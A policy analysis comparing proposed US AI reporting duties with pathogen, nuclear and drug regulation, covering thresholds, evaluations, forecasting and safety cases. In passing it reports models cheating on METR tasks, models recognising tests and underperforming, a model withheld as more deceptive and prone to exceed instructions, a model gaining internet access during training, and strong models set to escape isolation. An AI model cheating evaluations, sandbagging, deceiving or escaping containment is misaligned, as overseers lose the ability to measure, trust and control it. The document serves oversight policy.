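None of the capability entries specifies a test or a score. The AI research entry also covers only what a model does "when unprompted", but a model that writes a company's training code normally does so because an engineer has asked it to. Read literally, the phrase would exclude almost all of the research automation that developers now describe, however fast it became. The drafters may have wanted to exclude only demonstrations staged by testers.

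A second difficulty is which models the law would cover. A covered model is one "designated by the Secretary", who must give particular weight to whether a model is capable of the reportable activity. The bill's wording lets the Secretary designate models by name or by class, such as every model that passes a given test. Only designation by class would create a possession trigger, because a new model inside a laboratory would be covered as soon as it met the description. The department would not yet know about that model, so it could not designate it by name.

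*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, says that the country lacks a clear and formal way to learn "when something goes wrong". The bill's capability entries would go further, since a developer would have to report a model that can break into power stations even if it has never misbehaved. This is the bill's most useful feature for early warning, but it fits badly with the bill's title and with the requirement that activity must have "occurred". An ability is a condition of the model rather than an event, and the developer usually knows only when it noticed the ability. The required report allows for this by giving the date or approximate period of discovery.

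A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers based on their size. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes thresholds of compute, revenue and expenditure, and a new official who would receive registrations and incident reports. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the first federal registry of frontier developers. Such a registry would be easy to administer but, like New York's, would identify the developers without showing what their models can do.

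### An assay and an evaluation

A laboratory that finds plague bacteria only has to identify them. It doesn't have to estimate how many people its sample could kill, because the government has already decided that plague is dangerous. A second laboratory testing the same culture should get the same result. AI models have no equivalent of a species. Two models of the same size from the same company may differ greatly in what they can do, so each evaluation has to determine from scratch how dangerous the model is.

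A model's score also depends on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a developer gives a model one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks and it completes 12. Another team gives the same model 20 attempts at each task, adds a debugger and spends a week improving the instructions, and the model completes 47. If the legal threshold for reporting is 30 tasks, the model is reportable under the second test but not the first, even though the weights are identical.

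The second result is better evidence of what an attacker could achieve. A legitimate success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the tester missed the method that works. A sensible rule would therefore let one credible positive result start the reporting deadline, whoever obtained it, and would not let a later negative result stop it. This would produce some false alarms, for instance when a model has seen the answers during training. These seem tolerable if the company only has to file a short confidential notice, but they would be harder to accept if every positive result forced it to stop work.

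Even with the same weights, tools and tasks, a model's measured capability can depend heavily on what testers count as success. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, finds out how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

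Counting cheating as failure lowers the success rate and gives the shortest horizon, 11.3 hours, while counting it as success gives the longest, 270 hours. The 71-hour estimate lies between them, as one would expect from an estimate that leaves out the disputed runs. If a law required a report from anyone holding a model with a horizon of at least 24 hours, OpenAI would not have to report at 11.3 hours, which is less than half the threshold. It would have to report at 71 hours, almost three times the threshold, or at 270 hours, more than eleven times the threshold.

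The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, which is close to several recent estimates, the choice of scoring rule makes a difference of around 18 months of progress. Under the strictest rule, developers would reach the 24-hour threshold a little over four months after GPT-5.6 Sol, and the government would get its first report then.

Neither extreme is clearly right. If a model passes by reading the answer from a badly protected file, that tells us little about whether it could have done the work, and someone who steals the model can't rely on finding such a file. But some cheating takes skill. A model that breaks into the scoring program has shown an ability that a law on cyberattacks ought to cover, even though the tester records a failure on the original task. METR has also said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its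 current tasks, so the test can't reliably show whether a model has reached a 24-hour threshold.

A regulator could reduce the problem by fixing the scoring rule in advance and requiring the developer to submit all results, including disputed ones. It could also set the threshold within the range the test measures reliably. It would be reasonable to base a duty to notify on the highest estimate the developer cannot rule out, because a mistaken notice does little harm.

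Moran's bill might cover this case in another way. It requires a report when a model's behaviour indicates an attempt to deceive evaluators, circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorised access. It excludes behaviour that appears solely in an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior", provided the model is not in production deployment and would not behave similarly there. A test of software skill is not designed to elicit cheating, so on this reading OpenAI might have to report some of the cheating whatever the time horizon.

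### Models that recognise tests, and firms that avoid them

Bacteria on a culture plate grow the same way whatever the technician plans to do with the result, but some AI models can distinguish a test from ordinary work, perhaps because the files look artificial or the task resembles a published benchmark. A model that recognises a test may perform below its ability or refuse a request it would carry out in normal use.

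Testers can respond by training a copy of the model on similar tasks, which often brings out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. They can also compare test scores with records of everyday use. If engineers rely on a model each day for work that it fails in the laboratory's tests, the tests probably underestimate it. But these records should cover only work the company already does, such as writing software, so testers can't use them to check whether a test of a model's ability to make nerve agents is accurate.

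The developer's own incentives are probably a bigger problem. A hospital identifies a bacterium because a patient needs treatment, and reports it to CDC as a by-product. An AI company also has commercial reasons to measure coding ability, and may learn something about hacking in the process. It has much less reason to pay for a trial that tests whether novices can make a weapon with its model's help, particularly if a positive result creates a legal duty.

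Moran's bill does not require any testing. The time to report runs from when the developer knows or reasonably believes there is something to report, so a company that has not looked has nothing to report. Penalties can reach $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate one. The Secretary could demand records and summon witnesses, but the bill doesn't clearly give the department power to order a test. Reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and no government could use them to regulate the developer or take action against it, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty. These protections would remove some of the risk of reporting a discovery, but they wouldn't give developers a reason to test.

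The registration rule for pathogens is stricter. It forbids holding a listed agent without a certificate and makes no general exception for people who don't know they have one. An AI law could likewise penalise any developer that held an unregistered model above the threshold, even unknowingly, which would give developers a reason to test their models. But a technique invented next year may reveal an ability that nobody could reasonably have found this year, and it would be unfair to punish the developer for missing it. The law could protect a company from penalties if it had tested on schedule, used an approved method and handed over the results.

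Compulsory periodic testing is therefore close to essential for this trigger. Developers have used such schedules. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from the same year, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A legal schedule should also require a test before wide internal use begins, for the reason the hospital exposures illustrate, and another when the company gives a model much more powerful tools.

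The longer the interval between tests, the further below the threshold reporting has to begin. If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 in three months, so a developer that tests every quarter would have to report at about 14 hours to be sure of reporting before a model reaches the 24-hour threshold. With tests every six months, the factor is about 2.8 and the reporting level falls to 8.5 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, would trigger a report under the six-month schedule but not under the quarterly one. Both reporting levels are within the range that METR considers measurable. The calculation assumes steady growth, and a sudden jump between tests could still take a model past 24 hours before anyone reported it.

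Tests on fixed dates also encourage companies to prepare for them. A developer could delay a promising round of training until the day after the test, or submit the weaker of two versions. Outside evaluators could make this harder by choosing the version and the date.

### Weights that anyone can copy

A laboratory's inventory records a limited number of containers, and every transfer of a select agent normally needs advance approval. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 231 transfers in 2024. But a thief can take a perfect copy of model weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory can't show whether someone else has a copy. Biology laboratories often discover a loss by counting vials, whereas an AI lab would have to detect one from access logs and network records. Moran's bill therefore covers unauthorised access and evidence of copying, as well as attempted thefts that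 had a credible prospect of success.

Open publication creates a much larger problem, because some developers put their weights on the internet for anyone to download. If such a model were above a listed threshold, a pure possession rule would require every university, company and hobbyist with a copy to report it. The agency would receive thousands of notices about the same file, mostly from harmless users, while the people it worried about would not report. Exempting published models would be worse in one respect, since a developer could end its own duty to report by publishing the model.

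Pathogen law offers a partial answer, because many select agents also occur outside laboratories, as anthrax does in soil. The Code of Federal Regulations excludes an agent in its natural environment unless someone has deliberately introduced, cultivated, collected or extracted it. The duty falls on whoever brings it into a laboratory. An equivalent rule for published weights could exempt ordinary downloaders and apply to people who make the model more dangerous, just as a weakened strain loses its exclusion when someone restores its virulence. Moran's bill takes roughly this approach, covering anyone who substantially modifies a covered model, including by fine-tuning, in a way that the Secretary determines brings it up to a threshold.

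Enforcement would be much weaker than in biology. Growing anthrax takes equipment, skill and a source of the bacteria, whereas someone with rented computers can fine-tune a published model in private and in another country. The bill also refers to modifying the weights, so it would probably not cover someone who left them unchanged and connected the model to better tools. And a model that was below every threshold when published may cross one later, as users find better ways to run it. By then the original developer can report the danger to the government but cannot recall the copies.

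The useful time to report an open model is therefore before publication, while one organisation still holds all the copies. The developer would test the model with safeguards removed and with the best tools it could reasonably obtain, because some users will do both. If the model was already above a reporting threshold, the developer would usually have reported it by then under a duty to report possession. That duty would not cover a model just below the threshold, so a lower threshold would make sense for weights the developer intends to publish.

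## Must anyone report an experiment because it might create something more dangerous?

A duty to report that starts at possession applies only after someone has made the dangerous thing. A few American rules on pathogens apply earlier, when a scientist plans an experiment that could make a microbe more dangerous. These rules are the closest existing precedent for reporting an AI capability gain in advance, because someone has to judge what the work will probably produce before doing it.

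### Experiments that need approval first

eCFR's *Restricted experiments* requires a laboratory already registered to hold a select agent to get separate approval from HHS for three kinds of experiment. The first is deliberately making an agent resistant to a drug, if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. The second is making DNA with the genes for a listed toxin that kills half of test animals at a dose below 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. When the Federal Select Agent Program's *Restricted Experiments Guidance* was last reviewed, in 2020, only the genes for botulinum neurotoxin met that test. The third, added in 2021, is putting virulence genes from the original SARS virus into the virus that causes COVID-19, or the reverse.

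The laboratory applies in writing with supporting evidence. It may not run the experiment or keep anything it produces until HHS approves. Approval comes first because the experiment itself creates the hazard. If a technician catches a strain of plague that the laboratory has just made resistant to the usual antibiotic, that antibiotic will not work, however quickly the laboratory reports the infection.

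The virus that causes COVID-19 is not itself a select agent, but the Code of Federal Regulations lists hybrids of it and the SARS virus as select agents. A laboratory can therefore turn an unlisted virus into a listed one, much as a developer can turn an ordinary model into a dangerous one.

All three rules apply to deliberate work, so the scientist mostly has to know what the experiment is for. An AI law could similarly list deliberate work, such as training a model specifically to break into networks or removing the refusals from a model that knows a lot about virology. A developer knows what tasks it is training a model on, so following such a law would take little forecasting. However, dangerous abilities often arise as by-products. A model that gets better at repairing software will probably get better at attacking it too.

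### The "reasonably anticipated" standard

Biology experiments can also create something more dangerous by accident. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had added an immune-system gene to mousepox virus. The modified virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and many that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but the same method might have worked on a virus that does.

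Experiments of this kind led to a series of federal policies on dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results someone could also use to do harm. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged them and defined two categories. Category 1 covered work that involved a listed agent, including any select agent, and one of nine outcomes, such as greater virulence or resistance to treatment, if someone could seriously misuse the results with little or no modification. Category 2 covered pathogens that could spread uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease. It applied to work that would make such a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity, or would recreate an eradicated one.

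The policy applied if one of these outcomes was "reasonably anticipated", meaning that people with relevant expertise would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They did not need to be confident that it would happen, but an outcome that was technically possible but highly unlikely did not count. The definition contains no percentage, so two virologists could agree that an experiment had a 3% chance of producing a more transmissible virus and still disagree about whether the policy applied.

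The principal investigator, the scientist leading the project, made the first forecast when writing the grant proposal. A committee of at least five people at the university or company then reviewed it, and the funding agency checked the committee's conclusion. Category 2 proposals also went to a panel at the agency's parent department. The experiments could not go ahead until the funding agency had approved a plan to reduce the risks.

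The forecast had to reflect "current understanding", which in practice means earlier experiments and the known biology of the agent. Under the policy, institutions were to consider the known properties of a new or hybrid agent without an assigned safety level, and its similarity to existing agents. A reviewer could compare that reasoning with the published literature without repeating the experiment.

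Because forecasts can be wrong, the policy also covered research that did produce a listed outcome, whether or not anyone had expected it. Investigators had to keep reassessing their work. If they found that it might fall within either category, they had to stop, notify the agency and their institution, and go through the review they had missed, even if their original assessment had been an honest mistake.

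### From review to prohibition

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order's definition covers work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more pathogenic or more transmissible and could have significant consequences for society (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sent grantees instructions on 7 May and 18 June 2025 (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

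The replacement took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, drops the list of agents and applies to any biological agent. It names seven outcomes, similar to the earlier ones, and sorts research by how likely they are:

- The government will not fund research that seeks or achieves one of the outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it, if this could have significant negative consequences for society.
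- It may fund research that "could potentially" produce such an outcome, but only after a new independent body has reviewed the project and recommended it.
- Other research needs only the investigator's written statement that it falls into neither group, which the institution must also certify.

The new policy defines "has the potential" in the same words the old one used for "reasonably anticipated". It does not define "substantial risk", although the difference between the two terms now determines whether a project can receive any federal money.

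The rule on unexpected results is also stricter. An investigator whose funded research may meet the definition of prohibited research must halt it immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. The investigator and the institution can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years for failing to recognise and report such a result.

The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for creating the review body and 16 January 2027 for institutions to set up their own committees. It gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review system are in place.

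### Objections to the standard

Cara Baer, a lawyer, considers the line between "substantial risk" and mere potential one of the policy's main open questions, and expects institutions to need defensible procedures for drawing it (*New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control of such research, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, 2026). In the same article, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

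ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the federal office for health preparedness, instead describes the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. One policy is simpler than several, but scientists still have to decide what counts as a substantial risk, and until agencies publish worked examples, they can only find out by applying.

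Self-assessment causes a different problem, because the investigator who knows the experiment best also wants to do it. Under the 2024 policy, a forecast of danger led to extra review, but a forecast of substantial risk now rules out funding. Even an investigator who would never knowingly lie therefore has a strong reason to forecast a low risk.

The policy tries to counter this with checks and penalties. Funding agencies review the statements for every proposal they are considering, and the independent body may audit up to 25% of the negative ones each year. Baer notes that a false certification could also expose an institution to liability under the False Claims Act. These measures should deter obvious lies but are less useful against optimism, because an auditor would have to show that other experts would have expected the outcome.

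Critics also say that the rules cover too much harmless work. 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which it notes spreads slowly and is treatable. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), specialists warn that restricting carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. ASPR replies that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical countermeasures and is not meant to impede basic or applied research. The restricted-experiments rule usefully excludes resistance that an agent already acquires naturally. The seven outcomes have no such exclusion, so a project on ordinary drug resistance has to rely on the vaguer test of consequences for society.

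The policy operates through federal funding, so it misses some dangerous work. An institution that receives any federal life-sciences money must report its privately funded work of this kind once a year, but a company that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. According to the policy, stopping such work everywhere would need legislation. Most frontier AI training is privately funded, so a duty to report AI work because of what it might create would need legislation from the start.

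The older, list-based 2024 policy probably would not have covered the mousepox experiment, because the virus was not a listed agent and does not infect people. The 2026 policy could cover a similar experiment if someone thought to ask what the same change would do to a human virus.

### Declaring research by its subject

Nuclear safeguards show one way to require early reports without requiring a forecast of the danger. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme. Traditional safeguards centred on accounting for uranium and plutonium, but centrifuge research can advance a long way before it needs either.

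The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol of 1997 fills part of this gap. A state that adopts it must describe and locate research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is involved, if the state funds, authorises or controls the work. The state must also make every reasonable effort to provide the same information about other work in the country on enrichment, reprocessing and certain kinds of waste. The duty depends on the subject of the research, so nobody has to predict whether a centrifuge design will succeed. The protocol excludes theoretical and basic research.

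For AI, this would mean that labs declare programmes to automate AI research, find software vulnerabilities or design biological sequences. It would suit specialised teams but work less well for the main training run of a general model, which has no single subject and may improve all three abilities at once.

The nuclear timetable would also be far too slow for AI. States update the research declaration by 15 May for the previous calendar year, so work that begins in January may go undeclared for 16 months. They also declare approved plans for the next ten years, including for research, which gives some earlier warning. AI plans change too quickly for ten-year outlines, but a developer could describe its next six months.

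### A forecast before a training run

A closer AI equivalent of the pathogen policies would require developers to report before any training run that might take a model over a listed capability threshold. The developer would state what it planned to train, which thresholds the model might cross, how likely it was to cross each one, and the evidence for those estimates. It would also have to report before a large round of reinforcement learning on an existing model.

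Whether a report is required can depend heavily on whether the law refers to the expected result or to a non-trivial chance. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 24 hours, and a developer's central forecast for its next model is 16 hours. Past errors suggest the forecast could be off by about one doubling in either direction. If that is one standard deviation, and errors measured in doublings follow a bell curve, the model has a 28% chance of reaching the threshold, which is 0.58 doublings above the forecast. A rule based on the expected result would not require a report, but one that applied at a 10% chance would.

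Under the 10% rule, this developer would have to report any run with a central forecast above about 9.9 hours. If it could forecast twice as accurately, the threshold would rise to 15.4 hours. Poor forecasters would therefore report more often, which seems right, but developers would be tempted to exaggerate their accuracy. A regulator could prevent this by basing each developer's margin of error on its forecasting record, with a wide default for developers that have none.

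The team planning the run would have to make the first estimate, because nobody else knows the data and methods as well. A second group that does not depend on the run's success should then make its own estimate, and the report should include both. If they differed, the higher estimate could decide whether a report was due. The report should be confidential and should not stop the run by itself, because teams are more tempted to forecast low when a high forecast has worse consequences for them, as the 2026 pathogen policy illustrates.

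Unexpected capabilities would need a separate rule. If an intermediate version of the model reached a threshold the developer had thought unlikely, the developer would have to pause the run and notify the agency within a day, as investigators must now do with prohibited pathogen research. Pausing is easier for software than for biology in one respect, because the developer can save the model and resume later. Leaving thousands of chips idle is still expensive, so the law might let the run continue under stricter controls while officials read the notice.

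### What developers can predict

Developers are good at predicting training loss, which measures a model's average error on its training task, such as guessing the next word in a text. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company predicted the model's final loss from smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The company also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute.

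Loss is a poor guide to any particular skill. The same report describes a task on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published data on such forecasts in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance on specific tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the set-up could completely change the pattern.

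Simple arithmetic explains part of the difficulty. If an attack on a network takes 20 steps and all of them have to succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step the figure is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. The model's skill at each step improves smoothly, but a tester who measures only completed attacks sees almost nothing and then a rapid rise. Measuring the steps separately gives earlier warning, provided the tester knows what they are, but for a new kind of attack nobody may know.

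Some abilities also appear over a fairly short range of compute. The commentary *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research by Catherine Olsson and colleagues in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. OpenAI's early framework called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. That would allow two tests within a fivefold increase, which may be enough to catch a change as it happens but not to predict it before the run.

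Reinforcement learning may be more predictable than people often assume, at least on narrow tasks. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the earlier part of a run and predicted its later performance, in one case up to 100,000 hours of chip time. They tested the model on held-out problems of the kind it was training on. A dangerous skill that arises as a by-product is harder to predict. For biological weapons, a realistic test also needs human participants, so a developer can't easily collect a long series of results from small models.

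Events at OpenAI in 2026 also suggest caution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI then paused access. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra already existed by then, so the disclosure doesn't show that anyone had foreseen this before training.

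In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond its instructions. The blogger thezvi reproduces the company's account in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Two of these three cases concern how a model behaves rather than what it can do, so even an accurate capability forecast might have missed both.

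Developers rarely publish forecasts of dangerous skills before a training run, so outsiders have little basis for judging how accurate those forecasts are. A reporting duty would slowly change this, because an agency could compare each forecast with later test results and easily identify a company that kept giving a 5% chance to things that then happened. For the first few years, though, the agency would not yet know how reliable the forecasts were, and the rule on surprises would probably produce more reliable reports.

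### Safety cases before training continues

A developer that cannot predict what a run will produce may still be able to argue, in a safety case, that it can contain the result. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea from deployment to development, including training.

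On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to analyse with the rigour applied to aircraft or reactors. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

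The proposal would apply earlier in a model's development than OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. It came after a summer in which OpenAI improvised precautions. In August the company held back its largest planned training run while it trained and tested smaller models, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. In September it halted training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that training resumed on 1 October, with frontier training cut off from the internet.

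By 18 November OpenAI had adopted part of the proposal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. During training OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to escape.

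This approach depends less on knowing exactly which skills a run will produce, but it still requires a forecast. OpenAI can test its barriers only against existing models, and the run is meant to produce a better one. To argue that the run is safe, OpenAI must therefore assume some limit on how much better the new model will be. The barriers may also be weaker than their builders think. NDTV reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

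Thezvi doubts whether safety cases of this kind would be enough but thinks they would be a very large advance if OpenAI fully carried them out. For now, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A legislature could turn this into a reporting duty by requiring the developer to send an agency a confidential summary before the run starts. The summary would state the highest capability, measured by a named test, that the barriers can handle. If an intermediate version of the model exceeded that level, the developer would have to pause and notify the agency within 24 hours.

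## Why does drug law start at the first human dose, and what is the equivalent inside an AI lab?

A drug company can make a new compound without first predicting how dangerous it will be, and can test it on cells and give rats a lethal dose without telling the FDA. It must file an investigational new drug application (IND) once it plans to give the compound to a person. By then the company has results to report, and no volunteer has taken a risk yet. A similar rule for AI would let a developer train and test a model first, but require a report before the model could harm people who never agreed to be involved.

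### Human testing before 1963

Until 1963, American companies could test drugs on people without notifying the FDA. The William S. Merrell Company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data and never approved it. Meanwhile, Merrell sent more than two million tablets to over a thousand American doctors for what it called clinical research, and the doctors gave the drug to about 20,000 patients. Many did not know it was experimental. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the FDA had to trace tablets whose distribution Merrell had not been required to report.

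The marketing rule worked as Congress intended, since Merrell never got permission to sell the drug, but it didn't protect the patients who had already received it. Congress amended the law in 1962, and the FDA introduced the IND the next year. A rule that applies only at release leaves much the same gap for an AI model that its developer uses for months beforehand.

### What the sponsor files

Section 312.2 of the federal drug regulations applies the investigational new drug (IND) rules to clinical investigations, which are experiments in which at least one person receives a drug. There is no exception for the company's own staff. Drugs meant only for research in test tubes or laboratory animals are exempt if the company labels and ships them correctly. Some studies of drugs already on sale are also exempt if, among other conditions, they do not significantly raise the risk to patients.

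For everything else, section 312.20 requires the sponsor to file an IND before starting. Section 312.40, reproduced in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, starts the 30-day wait when the FDA receives the filing and lets the agency end it early. The FDA tells the sponsor in writing when it received the filing, which leaves little room to dispute the start date. No investigator may give the drug to a volunteer until the IND is in effect.

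According to *The basics of preclinical drug development for neurodegenerative disease indications*, the IND filing contains a general plan, a protocol for each proposed trial, manufacturing information, pharmacology and toxicology results, and any earlier experience of the drug in people. It also has a brochure summarising the evidence for the doctors running the trial. Much of this evidence comes from laboratory work that needed no IND. Sponsors have to prepare for the filing early, because FDA rules require proper records and independent quality checks for the animal safety studies that support it. An AI law could likewise let developers run early tests without reporting them, but require them to keep every result, including the unfavourable ones, for a later report.

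An ethics board, called an institutional review board in US law, must also approve the trial. It has at least five members, including one from outside the sciences and one with no other connection to the institution. The board checks that the risks are reasonable and that volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. The IND takes effect if the FDA does not respond within 30 days, but the trial still cannot begin without the board's explicit approval.

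### How often the FDA stops a trial

A clinical hold is an order to delay a proposed study or suspend one under way. It can cover all or some of the studies under an IND, according to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. The FDA can hold a first trial if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the filing lacks the information needed to judge the risk. Without the second ground, a sponsor could leave out an unfavorable toxicology result and wait for the 30 days to run out.

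In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's main drug centre received 1,410 initial investigational new drug applications (INDs) and put 125 (8.9%) on hold within 30 days. More than half of the held INDs became active within a year. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason for a hold, followed by clinical and then toxicology problems. Plant-based drugs have had more difficulty. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers 739 botanical INDs filed through 2020, and about a quarter of them were on hold or withdrawn after the FDA's first review.

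These rates suggest that the review has some effect but lets most trials begin on time. They partly reflect decades of practice, which have taught sponsors what reviewers want. The first AI developers to file a notice would have no such experience, so 8.9% is probably a poor guide to how often an AI agency would intervene.

When the FDA revised these rules in 1987, it limited its review of the earliest human trials to the safety of the volunteers and left the scientific design mostly to the sponsor. It wanted to remove obstacles to innovation, and accepted that a few badly designed studies would go ahead. An AI agency could adopt the same limit by asking whether the internal use of a model endangers anyone, without judging whether the research is worth doing. The FDA also acknowledged that a trial could change direction significantly after it began without advance notice to the agency, so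 it depends heavily on what sponsors report later.

### Reports after the first dose

Under section 312.32, a sponsor must tell the FDA and every participating investigator about a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. The sponsor has 15 calendar days after determining that the information qualifies. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must tell the FDA within seven days of first receiving the information, so a slow internal review does not extend the deadline. The rule requires some evidence that the drug was the cause. Otherwise, a sponsor testing a cancer drug in very ill patients would have to send an urgent report for almost every death.

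The 15-day rule also covers laboratory findings. Suppose a trial is under way and a new rat study suggests that the drug causes cancer. The sponsor must report the study if it suggests a significant risk to people taking the drug. The same finding would not have required a report before the company planned to test the drug in people.

This could be the most useful part of the IND for AI. Once engineers were using a model, the developer would have 15 days to report a test showing that it could break into networks. The developer would not have to foresee the capability gain, and the agency would already know which model the report concerned and who was using it.

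### Calculating a starting dose

FDA guidance from 2005 explains how to choose a first dose for healthy adults. The company finds the highest dose at which animals show no significant harm. Suppose that for rats this is 50 milligrams per kilogram. The same dose per kilogram would be 3,000 mg for a 60 kg adult, which could be dangerous because small animals usually tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than people do.

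The guidance therefore compares body surface areas. A rat has about 6 kg of weight for each square metre of surface, and an adult has about 37 kg. The calculation has four steps:

- 50 × 6 = 300 mg per square metre in the rat
- 300 ÷ 37 = 8.1 mg per kilogram in a human
- 8.1 ÷ 10 = 0.81 mg per kilogram, after a tenfold safety factor
- 0.81 × 60 = 49 mg for a 60 kg adult

The result is about a sixtieth of the 3,000 mg dose. Companies normally test a second species. If the highest dose that did not harm dogs, which have 20 kg of body weight per square metre of body surface, were 10 mg/kg, the same steps would give a starting dose of 32 mg, and the company would usually choose this lower figure.

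Animal tests sometimes fail to predict how humans will react to a drug. In London in 2006, six healthy men received an antibody called TGN1412 at 0.1 mg/kg, a five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six became critically ill because the antibody activated human immune cells in a way not seen in the monkeys. Staff had dosed the men minutes apart, too soon to see how the first one reacted. European regulators later advised giving a new drug to one person and waiting before dosing the next.

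AI has no equivalent of body surface area for converting a test result into a safe level of use. A developer can still start small, and can use simple statistics to estimate roughly how small. Suppose a model completes 2,000 test tasks without a serious incident. At 95% confidence, the true rate of serious incidents could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. Scripps News reports that, according to Anthropic, about 30,000 AI agents do research and engineering inside the company at any given time. These agents are copies of a model that work through tasks with some independence. If each completed ten tasks a day, a 0.15% rate would mean 450 serious incidents a day.

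At that rate, the developer would have to start with no more than about 670 tasks a day to expect at most one incident a day. A tenfold safety factor would reduce this to 67. The developer could then increase the number as evidence accumulated. The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real work. A similar assumption, that people would react to a drug as monkeys had, failed with TGN1412.

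### Three candidates for the first dose

A legislature could start the duty when staff first use a model, when they first use it for AI research, or when they first connect it to live systems outside the company. Each is harder to date than an injection. During training, developers repeatedly save versions of a model, called checkpoints, and staff may be using one while the next is still in training. They also tend to expand access gradually. An invented example shows how far apart the dates can be:

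| Date | What happens | Trigger it might meet |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Five researchers try an unfinished checkpoint to see how training is going | First use by staff, unless the law excludes testing |
| 20 March | Forty engineers use a newer checkpoint to write product code | First use by staff |
| 27 March | An engineer asks it to fix a bug in the code that trains the next model | First use for AI research, on a broad reading |
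| 6 April | A team lets it plan and run training experiments overnight | First use for AI research, on a narrow reading |
| 14 April | It receives a password for a public code-hosting service | First connection to outside systems |
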